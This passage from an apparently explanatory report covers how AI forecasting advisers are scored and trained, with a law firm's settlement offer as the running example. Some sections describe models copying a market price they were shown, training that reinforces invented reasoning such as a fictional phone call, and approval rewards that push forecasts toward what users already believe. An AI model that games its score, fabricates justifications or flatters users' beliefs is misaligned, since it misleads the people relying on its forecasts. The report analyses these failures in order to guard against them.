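| Trained on all phrases, suspect ones removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the suspect phrases | 61.62 |
| Trained on the suspect phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Legal experts with the same summaries | about 51 |

A model using only the 200 suspect phrases beat the experts, so beating experts on material like this isn't good evidence of legal foresight. But a model trained without those phrases lost less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that the summaries contain useful information beyond the obvious giveaways.

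That conclusion depends on having found the giveaways, which proved difficult. When two legal reviewers checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73%, and the AI model agreed with one reviewer on 67% and the other on 53%. Some suspect phrases may be harmless, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which could just describe a claim about wages. Other clues may remain, because deleting phrases doesn't restore facts that a judge left out. Watson and colleagues cite earlier research on the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when models had only documents written before the judgment. Those documents may also have lacked legitimate information that reached the court later, so leakage may not explain the whole fall.

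*Hindcast* (2026) argues that testing models on resolved questions may measure their recall of the outcomes instead of their foresight. It tries to recover the forecast a model would have made at an earlier date by giving the model an archive that stops at that date. The archive improved forecasts mainly when it covered what later decided the event, and it could make them worse when it contained only speculation.

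The law firm's records could have the same problem. The adviser's 35% relies on records showing that companies asked for an invoice breakdown before 80% of acceptances and 50% of other outcomes. If a clerk summarised the files after the cases closed, and was more likely to mention the request when the company had accepted, some of that difference would exist only because the clerk knew the outcome. The firm can check by looking for the original dated emails. For future offers, it can avoid the problem by saving the forecast before the offer goes out.

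### Two tests in 113 studies

Researchers have rarely scored the kind of forecast the supplier needs. Jiang and Wang looked for experiments in which a system or experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared a forecast of that response with what the person did. The forecast had to take the action into account and use only information available when the action was chosen.

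They audited 113 works published between 1999 and 2026. Of these, 106 had a main evaluation that they could classify.

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Whether the system achieves its goal | 40 |
| What follows actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responds to an action the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row scored a forecast that met all the conditions, and neither involved bargaining. In one, from 2014, software chose a learner's next tutoring activity at random, and researchers predicted what the learner would do. In the other, from 2020, people watched a robot succeed or fail at randomly assigned tasks, and researchers predicted how much they would trust it with other tasks.

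Jiang and Wang also checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that qualified. Three of the 25 had people take part in an interaction or role-play, but none scored a forecast of how the person would respond to a chosen move. Many of the others had models answer fixed questions about what characters in short stories or conversations know or believe.

The audit doesn't show how common such tests are across the field, because its search missed some relevant research and the two qualifying studies turned up only in a later search for such studies. One author classified all the works, knowing what the audit was expected to find. A second author checked the decisive cases without seeing those classifications and identified the same two studies. The audit shows only that the audited works didn't test the ability, not that language models lack it.

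Jiang and Wang propose an experiment to fill the gap, with one negotiation turn per participant:

1. Write two complete messages in advance. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the offer with a justification.
2. Build three predictors. One sees only the conversation, one knows only how often people accept after each message, and the full predictor sees both the conversation and the message.
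3. Save every forecast before choosing a message.
4. Choose a message at random, with equal chances, and send it word for word.
5. Record whether the person accepts in the next reply, and compare the predictors' Brier scores.

The full predictor has to score better than both of the others, with the lower end of the 95% interval for each difference above zero. If it beats the one that uses only the conversation, then knowing the message improves the forecast, though an adviser could pass this test just by predicting that people like concessions. If it also beats the one that uses only the average response to each message, then the conversation improves the forecast too.

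Each message is equally likely to be chosen, so a predictor can't improve its score by steering towards the one whose response is easier to predict. Choosing at random also does little harm, since a negotiator could reasonably send either message.

Missing replies could still make the result unreliable. Suppose there are 100 participants, and for each one the full predictor says 35% and the conversation-only predictor says 50%. The full predictor's lead on a missing reply could range from −0.1725 to +0.1275, depending on what the person would have answered. If ten replies are missing, the average lead is uncertain by 0.03, which is more than the expected lead of 0.0225 if 35% is correct. Jiang and Wang therefore recommend reporting the result under both the best and worst assumptions about the missing replies.

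Success would show only that the predictor can forecast the next reply to these two messages, not that using it leads to better deals. In the 2014 tutoring study, forecasts improved on new data, but the teaching strategy chosen using them earned a lower reward.

### A scoring record for an organisation

A law firm doesn't need an experiment to start scoring its adviser. It needs one entry for each offer, saved before the offer goes out. The entry for the $300,000 offer might look like this:

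| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the customer accept $300,000 in writing by 5 p.m. Chicago time on 29 January 2027? |
| Forecast | 35%, saved on 4 January with the model's name and version |
| Full forecast | Accept 35%, counter 40%, refuse 15%, no reply 10% |
| Other offers considered | $240,000 (60%) and $380,000 (10%) |
| Benchmark | 25%, from the firm's 40 past offers |
| User's estimate beforehand | 80% |
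| Exact wording shown to the user | "There is a 35% chance that the customer accepts in writing by 5 p.m. Chicago time on 29 January." |
| User's reading of it | "About 40%" |
| Evidence available | The firm's records and all letters received by 3 January |
| How the user chose the offer | Highest expected value, with no random draw |
| Outcome | To be completed from the lawyer's email account by someone who hasn't seen the forecast |

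The exact wording matters because readers can misunderstand a good forecast. The firm can ask the supplier, "What chance do you now think the customer has of accepting?" and score that answer too. Suppose the customer refuses. The adviser's squared error is 0.12, and the supplier's answer of "about 40%" gives 0.16. If the adviser had instead written "a real possibility" and the supplier had taken it to mean 70%, the adviser's error would still be 0.12 but the supplier's would be 0.49. The firm would miss that failure if it recorded only the adviser's number. After enough offers, it could compare wordings by how closely users' readings matched the forecasts.

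The firm should keep the supplier's understanding of the forecast separate from what the supplier believes. A supplier may understand that the adviser said 35% and still believe the chance is 80%, so the firm could also ask, "What chance did the adviser give?"

Scoring all four outcomes gives the adviser credit for anticipating a counter-offer. With Brier's original version of the score, a counter-offer would give

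0.35² + (0.40 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.515

A forecaster that gave each outcome 25% would score 0.75. The firm shouldn't mix these totals with scores for acceptance alone.

If the adviser changes its forecast, the firm should keep every version but score the one that was current when the offer went out. Otherwise an adviser could improve its record by revising its forecast after the customer's lawyer hinted at the answer. Someone outside the case team should receive a copy at the time. *Foresight Arena* uses a stricter method for competing AI agents. Each agent submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts before the deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards, so anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

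The record must include the disappointing cases and the unclear ones. If someone deleted a reply before recording it, the firm should calculate the adviser's score twice, once assuming the other side accepted and once assuming it didn't. The firm should keep forecasts about offers that were never made in the record, mark them as untested, and exclude them from the average.

The firm should compare the adviser with the 25% benchmark on the same offers and report each price range separately. If the share of $380,000 offers has risen since the firm began using the adviser, a better average score may reflect easier questions. The firm should set the review date in advance. If it checks after every reply and stops as soon as the adviser is ahead, it will sometimes mistake luck for skill.

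## Training an adviser on resolved outcomes

Developers can use saved forecasts and their outcomes to measure how good an adviser is and, with enough of them, to train a model to forecast better. Researchers have done this training with thousands of public events, and the best AI systems now forecast such events about as well as top human forecasters. But a law firm has far fewer outcomes to learn from, and most of its evidence is confidential.

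### The training loop

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* describes a typical loop:

1. Choose an event whose outcome is now known, and a cutoff date before it happened. One question asked whether the Trump administration would announce an end or a pause to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The cutoff was 15 January.
2. Give the model the question and a summary of news published by the cutoff.
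3. Have the model answer several times. Each answer contains some reasoning and a final probability.
4. Score each probability against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts do best on average.
5. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. Then adjust the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose the question is whether a company accepted a past settlement offer, and the model gives four different forecasts. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is above or below the group average. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better. The last column assumes that companies accept 35% of such offers.

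| Forecast | Company didn't accept | Company accepted | Average over many offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.155 | −0.245 | +0.015 |
| 30% | +0.105 | −0.095 | +0.035 |
| 40% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 70% | −0.295 | +0.305 | −0.085 |

Training favours the 20% forecast most after a single refusal and the 70% forecast most after a single acceptance. It favours the forecasts closest to the true rate only over many similar offers, so a few dozen outcomes can easily push a model towards the wrong forecasts.

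Some versions of this method also divide the results by how much the scores vary within each group. The researchers left that step out because it would change the scale of the reward from one question to the next, and they wanted to keep the incentives of the original scoring rule.

### Comparing five rewards

The researchers trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about politics, business, sport and other news. They tested the copies on another 965 questions. Each copy had a different proper scoring rule as its reward, and the set-up was otherwise the same.

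The five rules penalize mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 2%, the Brier penalty is 0.96, compared with 0.81 after a forecast of 10%. The logarithmic penalties are 3.9 and 2.3, so the logarithmic rule discourages careless forecasts near zero much more strongly. The spherical penalty changes smoothly across the range, much as the Brier penalty does. One of the two "beta" rules puts more weight on low probabilities, and the other puts more on probabilities near 50%.

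In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Ranking measures how well a model puts events that happened above those that didn't, and random guessing scores 0.5. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
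| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's lead over the base rate.

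The choice between the Brier and logarithmic rewards hardly affected accuracy. Across three training runs with each reward, the models trained with the logarithmic reward did slightly better even on the Brier score (0.165 against 0.166). Their average calibration error was also lower (0.043 against 0.066), although one of the three logarithmic runs was no better calibrated than the Brier runs.

The researchers also estimated where the errors came from. The Brier reward seemed to help the model use more of the relevant information, while the logarithmic reward made its forecasts less erratic. The logarithmic reward is a reasonable default for an adviser because the supplier will act on a single forecast, so consistency matters.

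A firm can get part of the benefit without training by taking the median of five forecasts. This lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training. Taking the median also helped the trained models, so a firm should try it before paying for anything more elaborate.

### Rewarding a correct guess

Honest scoring can discourage a model from guessing when a question has many possible answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gave a name and a probability r that the name was right. If r is the reported probability and p the true chance of being right, their version of the Brier reward has an expected value of

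p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = 2pr − r²

The average reward is highest, at p², when r equals p. A sensible guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns nothing. With so little to gain from guessing, a model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer. This raises the expected score of the 10% guess to 0.11, and honest reporting still scores best on average because the extra point doesn't depend on r. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved without any loss in the Brier score on the questions used to compare rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone gave the model no reason to report a truthful probability, and its Brier reward fell below zero.

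For yes-or-no questions, they used only the Brier reward. An adviser could be trained the same way to forecast whether the customer will accept $300,000, and with the combined reward to answer the supplier's question about what sum the customer will propose instead.

The quality of the questions mattered as much as the reward. Chandak and colleagues had AI models write questions from about 248,000 news articles, and more than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 filtered only for leaked answers.

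### Training on events that haven't happened yet

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small open models on questions about future events, so the answers could not leak because they did not exist yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the models received 500 questions about the next day, searched the web and made forecasts. The following evening, software looked up the outcomes and used the Brier reward to update the models. After eight days, the researchers tested every daily version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from the earlier versions to the later ones.

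The models did their own searches, so they could learn what to look for as well as how to weigh what they found. In the two studies of past events, researchers had chosen the background material in advance.

Live training can miss outcomes that arrive late. On average, the software couldn't find an outcome for 36% of the questions by the next evening, and Han and colleagues discarded those questions. In a settlement dispute, discarding late answers could bias the adviser. Suppose companies accept 35 of 100 offers, but only 40 companies reply in the first week and 20 of those accept. An adviser trained on the first week's replies would learn an acceptance rate of 50% rather than 35%. The adviser should be trained only after every deadline has passed, with silence counted as an outcome.

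### How good AI forecasters are now

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its human standard is the performance of *superforecasters*, people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The p-value for the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was 0.41, and for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16.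 These p-values don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison because the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which did better than individuals in randomized trials. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure.

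The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism of the design is fair. The two groups answered different questions, and the institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a survey of the field dated 19 November, still relied on the July result.

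Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
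| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The 2025 gap was too large to be luck. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better or somewhat worse than the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap for the summer, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Neither 2026 season shows a large lead for the Metaculus professionals like those Good Judgment cited in its July article.

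The live results therefore support the institute's conclusion, at least for short-term questions about public events. In the spring, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Both questions are very different from asking how one finance director will reply to a letter.

### Scores that come with a price to copy

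Each market question on ForecastBench comes with a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. The ForecastBench team found that some models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compares every entrant with the price it was shown. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when Dominus tested them individually.

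The superforecasters had seen the prices too, so this doesn't show that the comparison favoured AI. But much of a good score can come from the price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

The supplier's dispute has no market price, so the 51.5 is a useful warning. An adviser with the firm's records would probably do better, since the baseline models lacked the research tools that other entrants used. Someone choosing an adviser should still ask how well it forecasts without a market price. The FutureWorld models could also look up market prices during their searches, and Han and colleagues didn't measure how much this helped.

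### What private disputes lack

Training on public events may improve an adviser's forecasts in private disputes, but none of these studies tested that. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasting questions improved calibration on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. However, training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Since skill doesn't always carry over between two kinds of public question, it may not carry over to settlement offers either.

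Even excellent forecasters can fail on an unfamiliar subject. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and an AI solution to one appeared in September.

Private disputes differ from the training questions in several ways that matter.

The reward comparison used 6,400 questions, in 200 rounds of training with 32 questions each. The firm has only 40 past offers, just over one round's worth. A model trained repeatedly on all 40 could memorise which companies paid, and the firm would have no unseen cases left to test it on.

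**Confidential records.** A model trained on one client's letters might later reveal their details to another client, possibly the first client's opponent. Removing names may not hide the client's identity if the dispute is unusual. The firm can instead keep its records out of training and show the adviser the relevant ones for each forecast, so the adviser can still use the rate of 10 in 40.

**Replies that depend on the user's move.** The tariff question had the same outcome whoever asked it, but the customer's reply depends on the supplier's offer. Records of prices other suppliers chose may not show how this customer would reply to a price the adviser recommends.

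About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in general than on ordinary ones. The institute is working on a new test. The experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to improve gradually, but thought it was still behind the best superforecasters.

An adviser in regular use also affects the outcomes it learns from. If it persuades suppliers to stop asking for $380,000, its new records will contain little evidence about high offers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of feedback among the field's unsolved problems.

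### Why the explanation needs its own checks

The outcome can be used to score the 35% forecast, but not to check whether the reasons given for it were true. Suppose the model produces two answers about the $300,000 offer. One cites the firm's 40 past offers, and the other cites a friendly phone call from the finance director that never happened. If both answers end with 35%, they get the same reward whatever the customer does.

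Training can reinforce bad reasoning. When an answer scores above the group average, the model becomes more likely to repeat all of it, including an invented phone call in the reasoning behind a lucky forecast. Chandak and colleagues point out that this is especially likely with yes-or-no questions, because a forecaster with faulty reasoning can still be right half the time.

The reward comparison shows that training can change a model's text even when no reward applies to the text. None of the five rules depended on length, yet the model trained with one beta rule wrote about seven times as much as the model trained with the spherical rule. The model with the longest answers also had the worst Brier score of the five.

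Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent chain of reasoning may not support its conclusion, and that this is hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet. The firm can check an explanation before the customer replies:

- **Facts.** Each factual claim should match a document in the file. The adviser fails if it says that companies accepted 10 of 40 offers and the records show 8.
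- **Influence.** If the adviser says that the request for an invoice breakdown raised its forecast from 25% to 35%, a fresh copy that doesn't know whether the customer made the request should say about 25%. If the fresh copy also says 35%, something else produced the number.
- **Promised changes.** The adviser said it would go to about 65% if the insurer agreed to contribute. A tester can add that fact and see whether it does.
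- **Understanding.** A reader who has seen only the explanation should be able to report the probability the adviser gave.

The influence check needs careful wording. If a fresh copy is told that the customer did *not* ask for a breakdown, it should put the chance of acceptance at about 12%, the acceptance rate among companies that hadn't asked.

Developers can use these checks to reward the explanation, but they should keep that reward separate from the one for the number. Han and colleagues describe an earlier system that graded a forecaster's process against a list of criteria, and they object that a model can satisfy such criteria without forecasting better. For instance, an adviser that earned points for citing many documents might put too much weight on unimportant ones. It is safer to fix the number first and then train the adviser to explain it, without letting the adviser change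 it.

### What approval ratings do to the number

Developers may be tempted to reward an adviser for answers that users like. Users don't always prefer agreement, as the experiments on sycophancy showed, but suppose they give lower ratings to forecasts further from their own. If f is the forecast, o the outcome and u the user's estimate, the combined reward could be

reward = −(f − o)² − w(f − u)²

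where w is the weight on approval. If the true chance is q, the forecast with the best expected reward is

f = (q + w × u) / (1 + w)

With a true chance of 35%, a user who believes 80% and a weight of 0.1, the best forecast is 39%. That looks like a small price for happier users. But users can rate every answer immediately, and many forecasts never get an outcome. If only one forecast in five does, approval has five times as much influence, equivalent to a weight of 0.5. The best forecast is then

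(0.35 + 0.5 × 0.80) / 1.5 = 50%

A user who believes the chance is 10% would get a forecast of 27% on the same evidence. If the adviser had equal numbers of both kinds of user, its average forecast would be about 38%, close to the true 35%. A firm could miss the problem if it checked only the average, so firms should group forecasts by what users believed beforehand.

These figures come from a simple model, and none of the three training studies rewarded approval. But the model shows why even a small weight on approval isn't necessarily safe when outcomes are scarce. It is still useful to have users rate whether an explanation was clear, provided that their ratings never affect the forecast probability.

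### A proposed training and test plan

The following plan is a proposal and has no track record. It uses public events for training and keeps private disputes for testing.

1. **Collect public decisions.** Developers gather several thousand past decisions by governments, companies and unions, such as replies to merger bids, pay offers and ceasefire proposals. Each question states the move, the possible replies and a deadline. The background material stops before the reply, and a separate check removes questions that give away the answer.
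2. **Train the number.** The adviser gives probabilities for acceptance, a counter-offer, refusal and no reply. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. User ratings play no part.
3. **Train the explanation.** Developers fix the number and reward explanations that pass the checks on facts, influence, promised changes and understanding.
4. **Run a silent trial.** Ten law firms each save forecasts for about 40 offers over a year, with their clients' consent. Nobody choosing an offer sees the forecasts, so the adviser can't steer the choice. The firms share only the forecast, the benchmark, the price range and the outcome, and each keeps its letters to itself.
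5. **Test the effect of the move.** An insurer with many similar claims runs the experiment that Jiang and Wang proposed, choosing at random between two acceptable messages.
6. **Show the forecasts to users.** The firms then check whether users understand the numbers and whether the adviser holds to them under pressure.

The silent trial needs several firms because training may produce only a modest gain. In the reward comparison, training improved the Brier score by about 0.02, and detecting a gain that small takes an estimated 350 outcomes or so (see the section on scoring). Collecting them would take one firm almost nine years but ten firms less than one. The trial might take longer if some offers come from the same lawsuit.

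An evaluation should compare the trained adviser, on the same offers, with baselines that need no training: each firm's base rate, the untrained model and the median of five untrained forecasts. Xu and colleagues cite a study of several forecasting systems in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A firm might likewise need only a simple table of past offers.

The firms should set the pass marks before the trial begins. The figures here are judgment calls, and a firm with more at stake could reasonably choose stricter ones.

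| Test | Pass mark | If the adviser fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the silent trial | Better Brier score than every rival, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | Use the best cheap rival |
| Same facts from users who believe 10%, 80% or give no view | Average forecasts within 3 points of one another | Hide users' opinions until the adviser has saved its forecast |
| Main stated reason removed | Forecast moves by the stated amount, within 5 points | Show the number and the past cases without the adviser's reasons |
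| Users report the forecast they read | Average error of 5 points or less | Rewrite the explanation and test it again |
| Randomly chosen messages | Better than forecasts that ignore the message | Tell users that comparisons between offers are untested |

An adviser could pass the accuracy test but fail the test on randomly chosen messages. It would be good at predicting replies to the offers suppliers usually make, but the supplier couldn't rely on it to choose between offering $240,000 and $300,000. After sending the offer, the firm could still use the adviser to plan for a trial or set aside money for legal fees.
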